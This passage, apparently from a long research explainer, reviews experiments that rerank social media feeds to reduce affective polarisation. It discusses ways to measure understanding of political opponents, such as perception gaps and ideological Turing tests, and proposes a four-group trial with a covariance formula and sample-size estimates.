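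| Post | Bridging | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican explains his propane bill and long drive | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Republican mocks the carbon tax | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Democrat attacks Republicans | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.35 |

Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the attack on Republicans came first because our Democrat would like, share and reply to it, but under this formula it comes last. The formula does not use who wrote a post or whether she agrees with it, so it lowers attacks from her own side as much as attacks from the other. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed, by contrast, kept the ingroup's attacks. The Jigsaw rankers could only rearrange posts the platform had already selected, so they could not bring the propane user's post near the top of her feed if it did not start there.

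The three contest winners could add posts from outside the user's feed, including posts from both political sides:

- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of a person's feed with posts that did not fit party stereotypes, alternating between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning ones. One example in its instructions was news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. It left out strongly partisan posts.
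- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts on political and social issues with others that both sides were expected to value. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower rating became its score.
- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the posts a person saw in a day. The team drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and the rest from the centre, then matched them to each user's interests.

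None of these experiments isolates the effect of outgroup content. If the matching kept Add News's political mix intact, right-leaning outlets would have supplied at most about 4% of a Democrat's feed. Diverse Approval was designed to find posts that would not seem to belong to either side, and its ratings were a model's estimates of how two average partisans would rate them. The team did not systematically check those estimates against real ratings. Challenging Stereotypes came closest to adding posts from the other side, but it chose them for being unusual for that side.

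The next table shows the results for each ranker. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, and a negative number for polarisation means the gap in feelings towards the two sides narrowed. The remaining columns give changes in minutes a day. Asterisks again mark significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Empathy | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
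| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.004 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | +0.032 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.027 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.058 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.049 | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

### Warmer feelings without measured empathy

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Empathy towards the other side rose by 0.012, which is indistinguishable from no change. News knowledge did not improve, which surprised Stray and colleagues because they had designed Add News partly to raise it.

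The fall in polarisation is small. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, which is significant only at the 10% level. About half of the improvement in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side rather than warmer towards opponents. Our Democrat could contribute to that result by becoming fed up with other Democrats, without changing her opinion of Republicans.

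The empathy index combined answers to two statements. The first, "I find it difficult to see things from" the other party's point of view, is a reasonable self-report of understanding and is almost the same as the question whose answers changed most in Levy's experiment. The second, that it is important to understand the other party by imagining how things look from its perspective, measures whether people value understanding, and someone could agree strongly without understanding the other party. Agreeing with the first statement suggests less empathy and agreeing with the second suggests more, so the team had to reverse the scores for one before adding them. It presumably did, though the description of the index omits this step.

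The estimate for empathy is much less precise than the one for polarisation. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.07, so empathy could have improved by twice as much as polarisation fell without the experiment detecting it. The experiment had too little statistical power to show whether warmth can change without understanding changing too, but it does show that a change in warmth can't be used as a measure of empathy.

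Add News provides the strongest hint of a real difference. It reduced polarisation the most, but its estimated effect on empathy was negative, and the interval rules out an improvement of more than about 0.03. Diverse Approval had the most favourable estimate for empathy and the smallest effect on polarisation. The estimates are so uncertain that this reversed order may be due to chance.

The Add News result is also in tension with Levy's finding that opposing news made the other side's perspective easier to see, but the two experiments differed in ways that could matter. Levy's participants chose which outlets to follow, and those outlets were clearly on one side. Add News inserted posts from outlets people had not chosen, most of them centrist or on the participant's own side. A centrist outlet's daily news may calm people down without helping a Democrat understand why people vote Republican.

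### What less divisive ranking costs

According to the paper's summary, the five rankers together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, and raised time on X by 0.32. These figures are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Jigsaw rankers alone. The separate estimates for all five average only about 0.13 extra minutes on X, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. The summary's figures therefore probably describe only the Jigsaw rankers, and the separate estimates are a better guide.

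By those results, a less divisive feed can either raise or lower engagement. Participants used X on their computers for only about three minutes a day on average. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" feed raised that time by 16%, and the "Diverse Approval" feed cut it by 17%. Likes, shares and other recorded actions on X rose by about 24% with the first feed and fell by about 24% with the second. But use varied enormously between people, so a few heavy users may have strongly influenced these percentages.

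The two rankers that significantly reduced polarisation had no detectable effect on the total time people spent on the three platforms. This is the best evidence that a platform could make its ranking less divisive without losing its users' attention. But both rankers reduced time on Facebook, so this may not be true of every platform. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

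Stray and colleagues conclude that we cannot assume platforms have already found the best available combination of benefits to business and society. That seems right for X in particular. If its ranker had been maximising time on the site, outsiders should not have been able to increase that time by reordering a few dozen posts. X's formula gave most of its weight to likely replies and other actions, so another order could hold people's attention for longer.

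Taken together, the rankers also made people feel worse about the platforms. Participants reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something bad for the world, and an index of their answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations across all the rankers. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both put posts from strangers into people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that people may have valued. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker kept every post, changed only the order, and did not significantly worsen the index. On Bluesky, people with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed.

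These results suggest that reordering the posts people already get reduces hostility more easily than adding posts meant to broaden their views.

Platforms already use forms of bridging for narrower purposes. Stray and colleagues point to X's Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree rate the correction helpful, and to Meta, which has used a similar signal to rank comments. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps, according to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If enough people adopt it, researchers could study how authors respond to a different ranking.

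## How to measure the gap between engagement and understanding

None of the experiments described so far tested whether readers understood more or less after seeing the outgroup posts a ranker would choose for engagement than after seeing other outgroup posts. To test this, researchers need to measure how much exposure a ranker gives each post and how much each post adds to a reader's understanding of the other side. They can already measure exposure fairly well, but understanding is harder to measure because the quickest methods are also the weakest.

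### Counting exposure

In the 2023 audit of Twitter, the amplification ratio was 1.45 for outgroup tweets and 1.04 for ingroup tweets. A ranker that cuts moderate posts can raise both ratios, so it helps to divide the outgroup ratio by the ingroup ratio. For Twitter, the result is about 1.4, which means outgroup tweets gained about 40% relative to ingroup tweets. For Facebook's 2020 experiment, the result is 0.99, or almost no change.

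With users from both sides, auditors can also separate a tilt towards one party from a preference for the outgroup. Suppose a ranker multiplies the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning posts by t for everybody, and multiplies the ratio of outgroup to ingroup posts by g. The two effects reinforce each other for left-leaning users and oppose each other for right-leaning users:

change in right-to-left ratio for left-leaning users = t × g

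change in right-to-left ratio for right-leaning users = t ÷ g

Morosini and colleagues' data from automated accounts on X give 1.24 for left-leaning users and 1.50 for right-leaning ones. Solving the two equations gives t = 1.36, which means X's ranker gave right-leaning posts a sizeable advantage with both groups. It also gives g = 0.91, which means that, apart from that advantage, outgroup posts got slightly less exposure than ingroup posts, though the margins of error are probably too wide to rule out g = 1.

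Auditors can hold the pool of posts fixed by first excluding accounts the user doesn't follow, as Epstein and colleagues did in their audit of values. They would collect everything the followed accounts posted over the period the ranked feed covers, then compare the outgroup's share of those posts with its share of the followed-account posts near the top of the feed. If Republicans wrote 5% of all the posts from accounts our Democrat follows and 8% of those near the top, ranking raised their share by a factor of 1.6, and a wider pool can't explain the increase. Any further increase in the full feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow.

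Researchers can also reorder the posts in a feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from people's own X feeds, then reranked the posts by the values each person had chosen. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 would mean an identical order). Labelling the posts by their authors' political side instead would show whether X places outgroup posts higher than a random order would. But X had already picked these posts from a much larger pool, so the method tests only the last stage of ranking.

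Exposure should mean posts that reached someone's screen, since people never scroll to much of what a feed contains. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, but a software fault made their Facebook view records unreliable before September 2024, so they reported total engagements instead of the engagement rate they had planned. A study of over-serving needs view records, because a fall in replies to outgroup posts might mean that people saw fewer of them or that they lost interest.

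### Self-ratings and empathy scales

Researchers have four main ways to measure understanding. The table gives an example of each, using the carbon tax where possible.

| Measure | Example | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I can understand why some people might identify with the views shown" | 0 to 100 | People can feel they understand and be wrong |
| Empathy scale | "I find it difficult to see things from Republicans' point of view" | 1 to 7, reversed and combined with other answers | Mixes ability with attitude |
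| Accuracy about beliefs | Of every 100 Republicans, how many support a carbon tax? | Distance from the true figure | Covers what people believe, but not why |
| Ideological Turing test | Give three reasons a Republican might offer for opposing a carbon tax | Republicans' ratings of the reasons, compared with reasons from real opponents of the tax | Some versions are too easy |

A self-rating takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it often. Stray and colleagues asked participants short questions in their feeds every week, including how difficult they found it to see things from the other party's point of view. The researchers found no significant effects, possibly because few people answered.

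Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) explain the problems with self-ratings in *The Ideological Turing Test*. People may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or the one that makes them look good. They may also use the scale differently from one occasion to the next, which is a particular problem for an experiment that asks the same question before and after. Our Democrat might rate her understanding of Republicans at 70, read the propane user's post, realise how little she knew, and then lower her rating to 60 even though she had learned something.

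Brand and colleagues also object to self-ratings in principle, because understanding an opponent requires people to step outside their own point of view, and people who rate themselves are judging from inside that point of view how well they have done so.

There is some evidence that people are bad at judging how well they understand the other side. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a post on the blog Experimental History, reports a study in which 902 Americans wrote about why they belonged to a party, with half of them pretending to belong to the other one. The writers also predicted how many readers would believe them. Their predictions were about right on average but did not indicate which writers would succeed. However, most of the pretenders were convincing, and if the remaining differences between them were largely luck, nobody could have predicted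 them.

Empathy scales combine several self-ratings, which reduces random error but does not guarantee that the answers measure one thing. Brand and colleagues discuss a well-known scale of open-minded thinking, with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Other researchers analysed a 41-statement version and found no set of statements that validly ranked people by how open-minded their thinking was. The two statements in Stray and colleagues' empathy index may not measure one thing either. A post could change one answer without changing the other, so researchers should report the two answers separately.

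Empathy questions should also name the other side. Saveski and colleagues cite research suggesting that greater empathy within a group can fuel partisan conflict. On a general empathy scale, a Democrat who feels deeply for other Democrats could score highly without understanding Republicans.

Asking people whether they want more of a post measures their stated preferences, which can differ from both their engagement and their understanding. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The interviews show how people explain that gap, but not how common it is, because the researchers screened out people without it. People can also want careful news about the other side and still misunderstand it.

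### Guessing what the other side believes

To measure understanding, researchers ask people to estimate what share of the other party holds some view, then compare the estimate with a survey of that party. These questions have right answers, so people can't raise their scores by overrating their own understanding. If a Democrat guesses that 10% of Republicans support a carbon tax and the true figure is 30%, her error is 20 points. Researchers call the average error over many questions a perception gap.

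According to Experimental History, such surveys have found that Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think that sexism exists or that immigration can be good, and Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders or socialism. Saveski and colleagues cite Ahler and Sood (2018) as evidence that correcting misconceptions about the other side can reduce affective polarisation.

The blog post also raises two objections to these surveys. The first is that some people use the questions to express dislike, so a Democrat who says that nearly all Republicans hold some awful view may mean only that she dislikes Republicans. Paying for accurate answers would discourage this. The second is that researchers tend to choose questions on which they expect large errors. Someone with the opposite bias could write just as many papers about how accurate people are. A trial could reduce this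 problem by drawing its questions at random from a large existing survey of policy views.

People can also improve their scores without learning anything. If most questions are about issues where people overestimate how extreme the other side is, anyone who starts guessing closer to the middle will seem better informed. Stray and colleagues' "Challenging Stereotypes" ranker, which showed people posts that did not fit party stereotypes, might have this effect. A Democrat who saw posts from several unusual Republicans could make all her estimates more moderate, including those that were already correct. The questions should therefore include some where the stereotype is accurate. Even then, a perfect score would not show that she understood why Republicans hold their beliefs.

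### Giving reasons the other side would accept

The ideological Turing test comes closest to measuring understanding as defined at the start. To pass, a person has to present the other side's case well enough to be taken for one of its members. The economist Bryan Caplan named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human.

Econlib describes a 1972 study that used the idea before it had its name. Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked student supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical person on each side would endorse. Other students then said whether they agreed with the statements meant to represent their own side. Both groups rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by their own side.

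Brand and colleagues turned the test into a scored measure using three British disputes, over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. They asked 600 people to imagine chatting with someone on each side and to give three reasons that person might offer. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

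The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Under the absolute rule, a reason passed if people on the imitated side chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Under the relative rule, its rating had to match the average that side gave its own members' reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

The choice of rule can change whether one side appears to understand the other better. Under the absolute rule, vegans passed 32% of the time when imitating non-vegans, while non-vegans passed 71% of the time when imitating vegans. Under the relative rule, both groups passed 71% of the time. Non-vegans were lukewarm about everyone's reasons for eating meat, including those from other non-vegans, so even a perfect imitation would seldom have earned an "agree". But the relative rule may have made it too easy for vegans to pass, because non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of 4.49, which rounds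 down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A trial should keep the full difference between the two averages instead of converting it to a pass or fail.

There is still little evidence that the test measures understanding. People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. On Brexit, for example, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed rejected the idea that the other side was immoral, but under the relative rule the figures were 58% and 56%.

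People who said they often discussed a topic with opponents were no more likely to pass the test. Those conversations may teach people little, or people may misremember how often they have them. But if the test can't detect the effect of years of argument, it may also miss the effect of a few weeks of posts in a study of exposure.

American studies disagree about how hard the test is. In the study that Experimental History reports, each statement had to explain, in at least 100 words, why the writer was a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers paid 746 readers to identify the fakes, but the readers did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. Strong partisans were as convincing as moderates. In *The straw man effect* (2022), by contrast, Mike Yeomans asked partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, and found they had only a limited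 ability to imitate their opponents. People who knew more about politics were better at presenting their own side's case but no better at presenting the other side's.

The tasks may explain the difference. Almost anyone who follows the news can list what Republicans say they stand for. One commenter on the blog post objected that a real Turing test lets the judge ask questions, while a single paragraph lets a pretender stick to familiar lines. A statistical model could also tell the fakes from the real statements about 70% of the time. A test that nearly everyone already passes is useless for a trial because scores have no room to improve.

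A harder version would ask about one policy, then a follow-up question. Our Democrat might have to explain why a rural Republican opposes the carbon tax, then answer as he would if told that a rebate will cover his costs. Ten Republicans who oppose the tax would read her answers mixed in with those of real opponents, and rate how well each one expressed their own view. If her answers averaged 3.1 and the real ones 5.4, her score would be −2.3. A score of zero would mean she did as well as the real opponents. Gamba and colleagues had judges decide both who had the better argument and who was pretending. Asking judges both questions discourages people from reciting facts without taking on the other side's perspective.

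This version should be the main outcome, because the other side decides whether the explanation is right. The self-rating and the perception gap are easy to add and would show whether people only feel they understand more.

### Combining exposure and understanding

A short formula, which does not come from any of these studies, connects the two measurements. Take a pool of outgroup posts. For each post, let w be its exposure, such as the number of times it appears on readers' screens, and let k be the number of points it adds to a reader's understanding each time. If every post got equal exposure, the average gain per view would be E[k], the ordinary average of the k values. A ranker gives some posts more exposure than others, so the average gain becomes E[wk]/E[w]. The difference between the two is:

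E[wk]/E[w] − E[k] = Cov(w, k)/E[w]

The covariance, Cov(w, k), is positive if posts with more exposure tend to teach readers more, and negative if they tend to teach them less. The table gives a worked example using an invented pool of four posts by Republicans.

| Post | k | w | w × k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains his propane bill and long drive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Shares a news report about the carbon tax | 2 | 1 | 2 |
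| Shows his holiday photographs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mocks people who support the tax | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| **Average** | **1** | **2** | **−0.5** |

With equal exposure, the average view raises understanding by 1 point. With the ranker's weights, it lowers understanding by 0.25 points (−0.5/2), which is 1.25 points worse than with equal exposure. The formula gives the same difference, because the covariance is −0.5 − (2 × 1) = −2.5, and dividing by the average exposure of 2 gives −1.25. If the ranker had given the posts exposures of 4, 2, 1 and 1 instead, the average view would have raised understanding by 2.25 points.

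The total effect is the number of outgroup posts multiplied by their average effect. If our Democrat's newest-first feed shows her five outgroup posts that add an average of 1 point each, she gains 5 points. If her ranked feed shows her 12 that subtract an average of 0.25 points each, she loses 3, so the ranked feed is clearly over-serving outgroup posts. But if those 12 posts added an average of 0.5 points each, she would gain 6 points, and people could reasonably disagree about whether 1 extra point was worth seven extra posts.

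The formula assumes that each post has the same effect whatever else the reader has seen. But a fourth explanation of rural heating costs probably teaches less than the first, and an insult may make a reader less willing to take in the explanation that follows. The formula is most useful for comparing modest changes to a feed, where these complications matter less.

The covariance term equals the correlation between w and k, multiplied by the standard deviation of k and by the standard deviation of w divided by the mean of w. So if outgroup posts hardly differ in how much they teach, even a ranker that always picks the worst ones will do little harm. Nobody has measured how much they differ, but the invented values in the table, which run from −2 to 4, may greatly exaggerate it, since whole feeds have had such small effects on attitudes.

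### The missing trial

Researchers can't measure k for every post, because one view of one post changes too little. They can randomly assign people to see different selections from the same pool and compare the averages. A trial with four groups would be enough:

| Group | Posts inserted into the feed |
|---|---|
| Control | Non-political posts by strangers, with no added outgroup posts |
| Random | Outgroup posts picked at random |
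| Engagement | Outgroup posts with the highest predicted engagement |
| Bridging | Outgroup posts with the highest bridging scores |

Every group, including the control group, would get the same number of inserted posts in the same positions. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study seemed to dislike rankers that added strangers' posts to their feeds. If the control group got no inserted posts, that dislike could be mistaken for an effect of the posts' politics.

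Comparing the random and control groups would show whether outgroup posts build understanding at all. FlipFeed lacked this comparison. The engagement group's average understanding score minus the random group's would equal the covariance term times the number of posts people saw. A negative result would mean that choosing posts for engagement favours those that build less understanding. If the engagement group also scored below the control group, the extra posts would have reduced readers' understanding. The bridging group would show whether a different way of choosing from the same pool works better.

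The random group's likes, replies and mutes also show what people engage with before any ranker has made a selection, since chance decides which outgroup posts its members see. Researchers could sort these posts into explanations, news, jokes and insults, and randomly vary the mix from person to person. They could then test, in the same people and for the same posts, whether the kinds of post that draw replies also build understanding.

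To pick posts for the engagement group, the team would need its own prediction model, because platforms do not share theirs. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million engagement events, and the team could train a model on similar data. It could then combine the predictions using X's published weights. The model would still differ from X's, so the trial would test engagement ranking in general rather than one company's product.

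Participants should take the understanding test before the trial, after about eight weeks, and again about a month after their feeds return to normal. Eight weeks would give the novelty time to fade, and the last test would show whether any gain lasted.

However, taking the test could change people's views. When Gamba and colleagues had participants write in favour of a position they opposed, the participants' views moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.73 two to six weeks later. If a test at the start had a similar effect on every group, it could hide much of the posts' effect. The team could give the first test to only half of each group, chosen at random, and check whether those people responded differently to the posts. It could also vary the topic, so that someone who writes about the carbon tax before the trial writes about immigration afterwards.

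The trial needs enough people from both parties to analyse each party separately. In the study by Stray and colleagues, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. With a similar sample, an average result would mostly reflect how Democrats respond to Republicans.

### How many people it would take

The number of people depends on the smallest difference the trial should be able to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups with 80% power, meaning that a real difference of that size would come out significant at the 5% level in four trials out of five, the usual formula is:

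people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference, measured in standard deviations. The last column of the table uses the 22% completion rate from Stray and colleagues' experiment, in which 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Four groups | Installations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
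| 0.2 | about 390 | 1,570 | 7,200 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | 6,280 | 28,700 |
| 0.03 | about 17,400 | 69,800 | 319,000 |

The reranking experiments and Levy's offer of opposing news outlets changed affective polarisation by roughly 0.03 standard deviations. If the change in understanding is as small, any group of academics is unlikely to recruit enough people to detect it. Comparing the engagement and random groups may require the largest sample, because both groups see outgroup posts and the trial has to detect the effect of seeing one selection of them rather than another.

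The required sample size depends on a few design choices. If people's scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the sample needed. Some of that reduction is lost if only half the participants take the first test or if the topic changes. Testing three comparisons with a suitably stricter threshold increases the sample by about a third. If half the variation in test scores is random error, the trial needs twice as many people.

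More ratings per answer would reduce that error, and ratings are fairly cheap. In the trial with 6,280 people, asking each person for three reasons at each of three tests would produce 56,520 reasons. Getting ten ratings for each reason would take 9,420 raters if each gave 60 ratings, as in Brand and colleagues' study. Paying each rater £1.75, as the researchers did, would cost about £16,500.

Language models could rate the answers for less, but researchers would have to check the models' ratings against those of people on the relevant side. Experimental History tested GPT-4 in May 2024 and found that it mistook the fakes for real answers even more readily than human readers did. Newer models may be better judges, but the test is still whether real opponents of the carbon tax recognise their own reasons in the answers.

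### What outside researchers can and can't reach

Stray and colleagues' extension worked only on computers, so they recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on one, which makes the sample unusual. The measured effects are also weaker because the extension doesn't change what participants see on other devices. Suppose participants do 40% of their browsing on a computer, and changing their whole feed would raise their understanding by 0.1 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured increase would be only 0.04, and detecting it would take about 9,800 people per group instead of 1,570.

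Dropout could also differ between groups. Stray and colleagues found no sign of this, but their rankers were designed to make feeds more constructive. The engagement group in the new trial might see many hostile posts, and the people who dislike them most may be the most likely to uninstall the extension. The team should try to survey everyone it assigned to a group, including those who uninstalled.

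Errors in labelling posts would weaken the results further. A trial of this size needs AI to identify each author's political side and score posts for bridging. If one in five posts labelled as outgroup content were mislabelled and had no effect, the measured effect would be 20% smaller, and the trial would need 56% more people to detect it.

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. A similar fault in the new trial could leave the bridging group reading long posts instead of constructive ones. To catch this, Democrats and Republicans should rate a sample of the posts chosen for each group before the trial starts.

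AI agents are well suited to measuring exposure, and they avoid the problems of recruitment and dropout. Morosini and colleagues gave several accounts the same instructions and changed only the age, gender or location on the profile, so any consistent difference between their feeds was the platform's response to that detail. This is impossible with people, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old also behave differently. But an agent can't show what a person would learn from a feed. If it explains the Republican case better after three weeks on X, the improvement reflects the model and the text it has just processed.

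The companies hold the best exposure data, including which posts were in a user's pool, what their models predicted for each one and what appeared on the screen. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for some of this data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and X. Researchers apply through the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for all three. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. A separate provision covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform.

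The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse and elections. A study of whether rankers over-serve hostile political posts to European users could plausibly qualify, but researchers studying American feeds would have to show how their findings apply to risks in Europe. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. Companies may well object on these grounds to sharing their rankers' predictions.

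If researchers did get lists of candidate posts with their scores, they could separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the ranking, which outside audits struggle to do. But Article 40 only gives access to data. It doesn't oblige a platform to change anyone's feed for an experiment or to test what users understand, so researchers could use it to get w in the formula but not k. They could get both by running the four-group trial in an EU country and requesting the platform's records for participants who consent. They would first have to decide who counts as the other side in a country with six or seven parties.
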